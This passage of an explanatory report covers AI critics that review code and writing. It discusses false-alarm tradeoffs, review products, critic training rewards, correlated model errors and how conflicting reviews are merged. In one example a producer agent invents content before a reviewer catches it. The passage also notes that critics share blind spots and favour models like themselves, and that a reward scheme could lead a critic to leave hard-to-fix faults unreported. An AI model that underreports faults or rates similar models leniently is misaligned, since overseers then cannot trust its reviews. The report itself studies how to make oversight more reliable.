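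Suppose catching a certain fault saves 60 minutes, checking the finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Reporting the suspected fault saves time on average if the probability that it is real exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. If catching the fault would save only 6 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/16, or about 94%. So a critic should report a possible double payment even on fairly weak evidence, but should be nearly certain before reporting a problem with a variable name.

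OpenAI gave up some recall for precision in its code reviewer because developers stop using a noisy tool. It makes the opposite choice when an automated checker scores code during a model's training, where no person has to read the false alarms. In daily use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though a change doesn't prove that the comment was right.

### Context, execution and evidence

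Reducing both missed faults and false alarms is harder than trading one for the other. Trębacz and colleagues reduced both by giving the reviewer, GPT-5, access to the whole project and the ability to run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. They introduced the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

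Context affects precision as well as recall. A critic that reads only the refund function may report that it breaks R3, because it contains no line that logs the refund. If the function calls a payment module that logs every refund, the finding is false, and the critic can discover this only by opening the module's file.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report the most current measurements in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They traced bugs that people had found back to the changes that introduced them, and built 1,800 review tasks from these changes, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. Each agent received a change inside a copy of the project, without a hint that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. The score is the share of bugs that appear among the top five findings. On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%,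 up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. The score measures only recall, so an agent's other four findings could all be false alarms without lowering it.

On the company's own code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that nobody could infer from the changed lines alone. The agents had access to the rest of the project in both cases, so a critic with access also has to look in the right places. Prompting one agent to explore more raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost over five times as much. It therefore makes sense to prompt the existing critic to explore more before adding others.

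Agents also seldom run the code they review. Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some accepted a misleading comment or description of the change, the kind of error that a test run can expose. The best evidence that running code reduces false alarms comes from *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), which describes four specialised checkers that analyse code without running it. On a test set of only 99 programs, the four together caught 76% of the faulty ones but also flagged half of the sound ones, and every attempt to get that share below half without tests failed.

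The same system offers only limited evidence for giving each critic a narrow remit. Its combinations beat single checkers by 39.7 percentage points, but the correctness checker scored 75.9% alone, which suggests that the others were weak and lowered the single-checker average. Hydra Reviewer's 18 specialists also lost to a single agent, so the measured case for narrow remits is thin. They are still common, and they make it easier to say which faults a critic should have caught.

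Support for requiring evidence for each finding also comes more from practice than from measurement. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, suggests requiring any claim about behaviour to cite a file and line in the source, not rely on what a name seems to imply. It says this cuts false positives but gives no figures. CriticGPT's comments all quoted the code, but McAleese and colleagues did not test a version without quotations.

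A quotation shows that the code a critic is discussing exists, but not that the code is wrong. The false finding about R3 could include an exact quotation of the refund function. A failing test is stronger evidence. For R2, the critic could write a test that records a $100 payment, refunds $60 twice and checks that the second refund fails. Anyone can run it and see the draft pay out $120. A failing test still proves a fault only if it checks for behavior the specification requires.

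*Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You*, a practitioner's article, argues that a critic told to assess work tends to accept its premises, whereas one told to refute it has to construct an attack. In the article's method, each critic gets a different line of attack and must produce a failing input, a counterexample or a gap in the evidence. If the critic cannot tell whether its attack succeeds, it reports the work as refuted. If it cannot build a credible attack, it must say so rather than make one up.

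An instruction like that will produce false alarms. In one run described in the article, the critics raised 29 possible defects, of which 5 (17%) were real. A second group of agents identified the five real ones by trying to refute the critics' findings and dropping any that stayed in doubt. According to the article, these defects had passed conventional review, by the author and by AI agents, over months of use. That suggests trying to refute work can reveal faults that assessing it misses. But this is one person's account, and it includes no ordinary review with the same number of agents, so the extra effort could also explain the difference.

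### Finding first, then verifying

The refutation method works because it separates finding possible faults from checking them. The first step can list as many possible faults as it can, including bad guesses, because the second step removes many of the bad guesses before a person sees them. Checking one specific claim is also a smaller task than searching a whole change for anything wrong.

Anthropic sells a review service with this structure, introduced in March 2026. Several agents read a change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step then checks every candidate issue against what the code does. Other systems filter findings by a vote among critics, which counts opinions without rechecking the code. Anthropic's system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines, leaving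 approval to people.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The system reports issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, compared with $1.19 for Cloudflare's.

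All of these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* repeated them without independent measurement. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that more changes now get comments, as one would expect when a machine reviews nearly every change, but not how many of those comments were right.

The 1% figure needs the most care, because a finding that nobody marked as wrong hasn't necessarily been confirmed. According to Anthropic's documentation, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and engineers can ignore both. If the system posts 1,000 findings and engineers rate 50 of them, 9 as wrong, they have marked 0.9% of all findings as wrong but 18% of the ones they rated. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of ratings, so the true false-alarm rate could be close to 1% or many times higher.

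Individual cases are more persuasive evidence of recall. While checking a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the reviewer found an older bug in nearby code that wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. A person who read only the changed lines would probably not have looked for it.

### What to reward when training a critic

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques, with a planted bug as the reference. Many kinds of work have no such reference. Finding any single planted mistake in a short story, for example, would not show that a critic understands the story, and a critique can sound excellent without helping anyone improve the text.

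Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three answers to the question of what a critic should earn its reward for. In each case the producer, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, writes a draft, and a critic built on the same model writes four critiques of it. The producer revises the draft once for each critique. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, scores the results, and training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that scored above the average of the four. Only the scoring rule differs:

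- **Critique quality.** The scorer rates the critique itself and ignores the revision.
- **Outcome.** The scorer compares the revision with the draft and ignores the critique.
- **Joint score.** The scorer reads everything and asks whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the producer acted on it, and whether that particular weakness improved. Kim and colleagues call this TAIScore.

Suppose the critic says that a story ends too abruptly, and the producer leaves the ending alone but tidies the dialogue. The first rule rewards the critic for a sensible remark that changed nothing, and the second rewards it for an improvement it did not cause. Only the joint score gives the critic little credit.

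The producer's first drafts scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Kim and colleagues measured how much one revision raised that score. Separately, they trained the producer to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts, then scored its new writing.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Producer's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, no critic training | +1.49 | 75.41 |
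| Rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for outcome | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded by joint score | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| Joint score, critic and producer trained in turns | not reported | 76.72 |

Part of any gain comes from trying again. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and revising with a critique of some other text added 0.55. The gain with the joint score was 2.78 points, well above both, so the content of the critique mattered. The critic was also most useful to the producer it had trained with. Critics trained alongside smaller models raised the same producer to only 74.62 and 75.08.

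LLM scorers found only small differences between the three rewards. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, agreed with gpt-oss-120B on the best of the four critiques for 89.5% of prompts, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one scorer. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts and preferred those from the producer trained with the joint score to those from the untrained producer by 42 to 3. But they did not compare the joint score with the other two rewards, so no human comparison supports the ranking of the rewards.

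The ranking is also for improving prose, not for finding faults. A critic that gets no credit when the producer fails to fix a fault has an incentive to avoid reporting faults that are hard to fix, even serious ones. That may be acceptable when the aim is a better draft, but those faults are worth reporting when a person could fix what the producer cannot.

### When to interrupt a long task

The critics described so far review finished drafts. Coding agents now work through long tasks of searching, editing and testing, and a wrong decision early on can waste all the work that follows. A critic that reviews the work in progress can flag errors sooner, but it may also object to a sensible intermediate step that looks wrong only because the work is unfinished.

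A critic can score the work without giving the producer any feedback. In OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a critic model estimates a run's chance of success while it is in progress, and a low score can stop the run or trigger another attempt. The score doesn't show the agent what went wrong.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses written notes instead. Its critic reviews the agent's work every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews immediately when the agent repeats itself, keeps hitting errors, makes no progress or claims to have finished. These immediate reviews can catch an agent repeating a failed command several turns before the next regular review. The regular reviews can catch an agent that is confidently editing the wrong file, which would not trigger an immediate review. After any review, the critic can let the agent continue without comment.

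When the critic finds a problem, it proposes a note with four parts: the kind of problem, the evidence, the smallest useful correction, and a test for when the problem is solved. A separate call to the critic's model then audits the note. This call can reject the note for weak evidence or an unnecessary correction, but cannot rewrite it. Only one note can be open at a time, so the agent never has to choose between competing instructions. Later reviews may improve the advice but not the test.

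Opera also separates following the advice from solving the problem. Suppose the advice in a note on the refund function is to count earlier refunds, and the note stays open until the second $60 refund fails. The agent adds a running total but doesn't update it after each payment. The agent has followed the advice, but the shop still pays $120, so the note stays open until a second audit finds evidence that the problem is gone.

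Mei and colleagues tested the scheme on three sets of programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the producer was Qwen3.8-27B and the critic was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Best of four other critic methods | 71.9 | 78.7 | 39.5 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
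| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

Most critic methods' scores varied by two to five points between runs, so Opera's lead of up to two points over the best rival could be chance. The gain over having no critic is clearer on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Removing the audits eliminated about two-thirds of that gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. This is the best available measurement of how much an evidence requirement helps, although the ablation removed both audits at once. Opera's critic cannot open files or run tests itself, and relies on output the agent already produced.

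Interruptions also do harm. With the critic, stronger producers solved more tasks that they had always failed without it, but they also failed more tasks that they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger models act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong. A false alarm can therefore lead a capable producer to fail a task it would otherwise have solved, in addition to taking time to read.

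The smaller producers may have improved simply because their critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more capable, so Mei and colleagues also let each producer act as its own critic. This still raised the DeepSWE scores of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each, though it used more computation than the version without a critic. Self-review worked better here than in most of the earlier experiments, perhaps because the critic steps in before the producer has settled on an answer. The weakest producer, Qwen3.5-9B, gained at most 2.7 points from its own notes on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, compared with at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's, probably because it missed the same problems as a critic that it had missed as a producer.

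## Why reviewers share mistakes, and how to make them independent

How much a panel of critics can find depends on how far their misses overlap, as well as on how good each critic is.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose each critic catches a given fault with probability p, and a miss by one critic makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. All n critics then miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the panel catches it with probability

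1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each critic catches half of the faults, three critics together catch 87.5%.

Now suppose that a share c of the faults lies in a *shared blind spot*, meaning that no critic on the panel ever catches them. A critic that still catches a share p of all faults must catch the remaining ones at a higher rate, q = p/(1 − c). The panel then catches

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With p = 50% and c = 30%, q is about 71%, and the two assumptions soon give very different results.

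| Critics | Caught if misses are unrelated | Caught with a 30% blind spot | Share of the missed faults that lie in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 64.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 68.4% | 95% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 69.9% | over 99% |

With the blind spot, critics of this kind can't find more than 70% of the faults, however many critics there are. After three reviews, nearly a third of the faults remain, and 95% of those are ones that no critic of this kind would ever find (last column). A fourth critic of the same kind would therefore be almost useless, but a different kind of check could help a lot.

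Song's experiment with repeated reviews suggests a rough, realistic value for c. Recall rose from 52.9% with one review to 62.0% with two, which fits the formula if the blind spot is about 36%. A third review would then raise recall only to 63.6%. This calculation doesn't test the model, because a formula with two unknowns will always fit two measurements.

Real faults don't divide into visible and invisible ones. Suppose instead that every critic catches half of the faults 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each critic still catches 50% on average, but three together catch only 63.5%, and ten catch 83%. Adding critics keeps helping, but slowly. These critics have nothing in common except that they all find the same faults hard, so critics can miss many of the same faults even if they come from different developers and had different training.

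### Programs written by separate people

Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and chooses the output by vote. The Airbus A310 used a two-version system to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected it when the two programs disagreed. The case for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail on different inputs.

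Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

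Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99.03% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If their failures had been unrelated, there would have been only about 126 such cases, given how often each program failed on its own. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees as well. Students from the two universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the rest.

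Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for shared mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults first and leave the common ones. An AI review could have the same effect, since each round removes the faults that this kind of critic can detect and leaves the rest.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Butler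 and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

LLMs have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to produce (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), but they haven't made the versions any more independent.

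### Models that agree on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often LLMs make the same mistake. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong. On Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions), the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options), the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

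Shared wrong answers are particularly harmful in review. If a critic checks a calculation by redoing it and gets the same wrong answer as the producer, it will pass the work.

Models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accuracy could matter more than either. In the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Part of that may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models that give the right answer are then marked wrong together.

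Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. On Helm, one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm ranks the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. The models were presumably right to reject some of those applicants, so the 20% is not all error. But adding firms stopped helping, much as adding critics stops helping when they share a blind spot.

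Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time, and they choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A κ of zero means that the models agree no more often than chance predicts. The full measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities the models give to every option instead of just their final choices.

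Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of that reflects the accuracy of the judged models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two.

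Errors also became more alike as models became more capable. Combining the models that are the best individual critics may therefore help the least. Both studies used models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing a program.

A newer measurement on real code seems to suggest the opposite. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a comparison that the security firm Echo published in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source libraries for vulnerabilities. Of the 121 distinct issues they reported, 100 came from a single model, 20 from two models and one from all three. The models also did well on different libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven validated findings on one library, while on another, GLM-5.3 found six validated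 issues that the other two models had missed.

This low overlap is good evidence that each model finds faults the others don't, but weak evidence about what they all miss, because faults that nobody found are not among the 121. Overlap would also be low if each model found only a small share of the faults. Suppose each of three critics catches 5% of the faults. Together they catch 14.3% if their misses are unrelated, and 14.0% if 30% of the faults are ones that none of them can catch, so this shared blind spot makes almost no difference. It starts to matter when each critic catches a larger share of the faults or when there are many critics.

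Two other things could have made the models look more different than they are. Echo ran each model only once, and a second run of the same model might also have found different issues. Some of the 121 issues may also be false alarms, which different models are less likely to share than real issues. Echo ran automated proof-of-concept tests on 55 of the more serious findings, and 42 passed.

### Another sample

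There are four main ways to make critics miss different mistakes: sampling the same model again, using a different model family, giving each critic different information, and having each critic check the work by a different method.

The easiest way to get another review is to run the same model again in a fresh session. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so a second run may notice something the first missed. But both runs have the same trained knowledge. If the model doesn't know that a certain library function rounds its result, running it again won't supply that fact. Repeated runs are therefore much better at catching errors the model overlooked than errors it lacks the knowledge to recognize.

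### Another model family

A critic from another developer has at least partly different training, which may cover things the producer's training didn't. Such a critic can be worth adding even if it is weaker. In the example with the 30% blind spot, running the 50% critic a second time raises the share of faults caught to 64.3%. Adding a critic that catches only 30% of the faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the first critic's, raises it to 65%.

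In April 2026, GitHub released a feature of this kind for its coding assistant, Copilot. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* explains that when a Claude model is writing the code, a reviewer called Rubber Duck runs on GPT-5.4. Copilot calls the reviewer after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, and after writing tests but before running them. It can also call the reviewer when it gets stuck, and the developer can ask for a critique at any time. The reviewer returns a short list of unfounded assumptions, overlooked cases and conflicts with other parts of the project.

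On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet with the Rubber Duck reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus alone. With the reviewer, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher on tasks that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest subset.

The results don't show that using a reviewer from a different model family caused the gain. They include no run in which a second Sonnet session did the reviewing, and GPT-5.4 may simply be a better programmer than Sonnet. The example bugs don't show it either, because a fresh Sonnet session might have found both. In one, a scheduler would have exited as soon as it started, without running any jobs. In the other, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of four categories from a search.

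GitHub's later test, from December 2026, is more useful because it compares setups at the same cost. It used ReviewBench, a benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. According to *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), the benchmark draws on several sources to decide which issues are real. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that, at a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best setup with only one of the models caught 61.3%.

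Since both setups cost the same, the gain can't come simply from more reviewing, but it is modest. The two-model setup missed 33.8% of critical bugs instead of 38.7%, or about one in eight fewer. Help Net Security gives no margin of error. If the benchmark held 200 critical bugs, the difference would be about ten bugs, which could easily be luck. GitHub was also testing its own product on its own benchmark, and used the results to help design the product's three review tiers.

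Mixing model families could plausibly help, and the best available comparison supports it, but the measured gain is small. It is easy to try for anyone who already has access to both models. A team that has to choose between adding a second family and giving its existing critic better information should probably start with the information.

### Other information

Two critics can also have access to different material. For example, only one may be able to open the payment module that logs the refunds.

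Giving a reviewer less information sometimes helps. Waites designed his document-writing system, the Perseverance Composition Engine, around the idea that checking facts and judging an argument need different information. The system therefore has two reviewers. One reads the sources so that it can tell whether a claim is invented, but it may fill gaps in a badly explained argument from memory and not notice that other readers would be lost. The other works without the sources, so it notices those gaps.

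The producer, which Waites calls the Composer, writes a draft from the sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and labels it substantiated or fabricated. If even one claim lacks support, the draft is labeled fabricated and goes back with a list of the problems. A substantiated draft goes to the Critic, which sees the draft and the specification but not the sources, and scores the draft from 0 to 100. If the score is below 85, the draft returns to the Composer with all the feedback so far.

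One task shows what each reviewer contributed. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review using only a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets.

| Attempt | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes | The Corroborator rejected it |
| 2 | Asked for clarification and offered no document | The Corroborator rejected it |
| 3 | Listed the titles and authors | Substantiated, but the Critic gave it 28 |
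| 4 | Declined to invent themes and proposed four alternatives | The Critic gave it 85 |
| 5 | Developed the refusal further | The Critic gave it 92 |

The Corroborator alone would have accepted the third attempt, which was accurate but not what the task asked for. The Critic alone might have accepted the first, because it could not know that the themes were invented. While it worked, the Composer could read material about how institutions encourage honesty, and Waites acknowledges that this shaped how it expressed its refusal.

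Of 474 tasks, 327 succeeded, 86 failed, 60 were aborted by users or the system, and one was still running. Successful tasks cost $0.29 on average. The Corroborator classed 381 of 733 reviewed drafts (52%) as fabricated. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, quality rose by an average of 79% from the first scored draft to the last.

Both headline figures are weaker than they look. Nobody independently checked the Corroborator's verdicts, so it is unclear how many of the 381 drafts contained unsupported claims. The nearly even split between the two verdicts, which Waites treats as a sign of genuine quality control, could also result from random verdicts. The 79% is an average of relative gains, which low first scores inflate. For example, the impossible task's rise from 28 to 92 counts as a 229% gain. The average rise was 24.9 points on the 100-point scale. The system's own Critic gave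 all of these scores, and a draft keeps going back until it reaches 85, so successful projects end with high scores almost by definition.

The design is sensible, but there was no control group, such as one reviewer with access to everything, so we don't know whether hiding the sources from the Critic made the documents better. Every agent ran on Claude 4.5 models, people supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

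A test by Anthropic's researchers, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), provides stronger evidence that information matters. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four open-source projects with 21 known *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. In one setting the model had to work out the rules from the code, and in the other the researchers told it the rule. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

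| Method | Found with the code alone | Found with the code and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running the program on many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (solving for inputs that reach a given state) | 0 | 13 found by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Giving the reviewer one sentence about what the code must do nearly doubled the number of bugs it found. Switching to a better model helped less. Mythos 5.2, a later version, found 15 bugs when given only the code.

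The researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice by supplying the rule that the bug broke. A critic with a full specification has to check every rule in it, most of which the code obeys. Memory may also have helped the models. Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code, so the absolute scores are an unreliable guide to performance on new bugs. The comparison between the two settings is less affected, because both used the same model and the same bugs.

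For the refund function, the critic should likewise be given R2 in full, including the words "counting earlier partial refunds". A critic that has to infer the rule from the draft will see a comparison with the order's price and may conclude that the price was the intended limit. It would then repeat the producer's misreading, whichever company trained it.

### Another method

All the critics described so far read the work and reason about it. A test runs the program, so its result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. The errors it misses are therefore the least likely to be ones an LLM also misses.

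But a different method also has to be good at finding the fault in question. In Anthropic's test, fuzzing and symbolic execution found nothing when they had only the code, so adding them to a code review would not have raised recall. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but it can't detect that a $120 refund on a $100 order is wrong unless someone has supplied the rule. Even with the rule, it found only one of the 21 bugs.

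Rule-based analysis is another option. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that GitHub runs its CodeQL tool alongside AI scanning. CodeQL builds a model of the program and searches it for known vulnerability patterns, such as a user's text going straight into a database query. The AI scan looks for flaws in business logic and covers programming languages that CodeQL doesn't. GitHub hides AI findings that repeat a CodeQL alert. The two should complement each other, because a fixed rule can't be misled by a reassuring comment in the code, while a fault like the one in the refund function matches no general pattern. However, GitHub has published no figures on how much their findings overlap.

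Testing can also confirm other critics' findings, although it can be slow. Help Net Security also mentions a study of networking software by the security firm Forescout, in which automated analysis produced 312 distinct candidate vulnerabilities in about 10 hours. Researchers spent about 80 more hours validating them and confirmed 99.

A test is only as independent as the person or model that wrote it. The producer's own $120 test of the refund function passes because the code and the test share the same misreading of R2. A fresh session that sees R2 but not the draft is more likely to write the test with two $60 refunds. It may still misread R2 the same way, particularly if the wording is ambiguous, because both sessions work from the same sentence.

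## How conflicting reviews are settled

The more independent critics are, the more their reports differ. Someone has to merge the findings that describe the same fault, decide which findings stand, rank them by severity, send them to the producer as one list, and record how the producer answered each one.

Suppose three critics review the draft of the refund function. Critic A reports that the comparison ignores earlier partial refunds, which breaks R2. Critic B approves the draft. Critic C reports that the function never checks whether the order exists, which breaks R4. A is right, but C is wrong because the file that receives refund requests rejects unknown orders before it calls the function. Nobody can learn this from the function alone.

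### Deciding which findings are the same

The system first merges reports of the same problem because the later steps depend on it. If two critics report the ignored refunds and the system treats their reports as separate findings, each finding gets one vote, and a rule that requires two votes discards both.

Merging too much is also harmful. If the shop offers discounts, a fourth critic might point out that the function compares the refund with the order's list price, although the customer may have paid less. This finding concerns the same line and requirement as A's, and the two reports would probably read alike. If the system merges them, the producer may make the function add up the earlier refunds, close the merged finding and leave the discount problem in place.

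*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the result depends on the rule for calling two things the same. The researchers took AI-written explanations of surprising biological experiments, each with a chain of causes from a first event to the observed result, and altered them in known ways. They then compared three rules: word overlap, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and an LLM with written criteria.

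All three rules correctly matched explanations that differed only in wording. When Byun and colleagues replaced the first event in the chain, which should count as a different explanation, word overlap recognised none of the pairs as different, embeddings recognised 8% and the LLM 83%. The LLM's figure fell to 38% without the written criteria and rose to 96% when it had to compare the explanations step by step. A system that merges findings by text similarity could therefore easily lose the discount problem, although nobody has run this test on code findings.

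For code, a stricter rule is to merge two findings only if one failing test exposes both. A test that issues two $60 refunds on a $100 order exposes A's fault. The discount fault needs a different test, such as a $100 refund to a customer who paid $80, so the two findings stay separate.

### Pooling, voting and opening the files

With the three original critics, the common rules give three different results.

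| Rule | A's finding (real) | C's finding (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all findings | Published | Published |
| Majority vote (two of three) | Discarded | Discarded |
| Judge who opens the files | Published | Discarded |

The majority vote does badly because it counts B's approval as a vote against A. B may never have checked for a second refund, in which case its approval is not evidence against A's claim.

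To check A's finding, the judge reads R2, looks at the comparison and tries two $60 refunds. To check C's, it looks for every place that calls the refund function. Finding one caller that rejects unknown orders isn't enough to reject C's finding, because C would still be right if another file called the function without that check.

Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reprints GitHub's account of its review product, which includes an example where voting works better. Three reviewers read a change to a product catalogue, and all three notice that the code gives a time in seconds where the cache requires milliseconds. Two notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One warns that a missing product will crash the app, but another file already handles that case. Requiring one vote would publish all three findings, including the false one. Requiring two would publish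 only the two real ones, and requiring three would drop the renaming bug. The best threshold depends on how many reviewers notice each bug, so it can vary from one change to the next, as GitHub acknowledges.

Some systems have the judge choose between whole reviews. The United Nations University (UNU) documents a tool for assessing large collections of academic papers. Two models score each paper, and the score sets a recommendation: 85 or more means accept, 70 to 84 means accept with revisions, 50 to 69 means revise and resubmit, and anything lower means reject. When the recommendations differ, an AI judge reads the paper and both reviews, then chooses one of the reviews.

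Calling the judge only when two models disagree about acceptance saves compute, because the judge reads only the disputed papers. However, scores of 84 and 86 count as a conflict because they fall on opposite sides of the acceptance cutoff, while scores of 70 and 84 don't. If both models overlook the same flaw and recommend acceptance, the judge never sees the paper. Having the judge pick one review over the other also works poorly when each is partly right. If each review contains one real fault and one false alarm, choosing either one keeps a false alarm and discards a real fault. For fault-finding, the judge should rule on each finding separately.

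### The arithmetic of the rules

As an example, four critics review the same work independently, and each has a 50% chance of flagging a given real fault and a 10% chance of flagging a given false one. Pooling publishes a real fault unless all four critics miss it, so the chance of publishing it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. A two-vote rule also loses any real fault that exactly one critic reports. That happens 4 × 0.5⁴ = 25% of the time, so the chance of publishing the fault falls to 69%.

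In the last row of the table, a judge reads the pooled findings and keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The two right-hand columns show each rule's results for work that has 10 real faults and 20 things that could be mistaken for faults.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a real fault | Chance of publishing a false one | Published, real + false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 50% | 10% | 5.0 + 2.0 | 71% |
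| Pool four critics | 94% | 34% | 9.4 + 6.9 | 58% |
| At least two votes | 69% | 5% | 6.9 + 1.0 | 87% |
| At least three votes | 31% | 0.4% | 3.1 + 0.1 | 98% |
| Pool, then judge | 84% | 3% | 8.4 + 0.7 | 92% |

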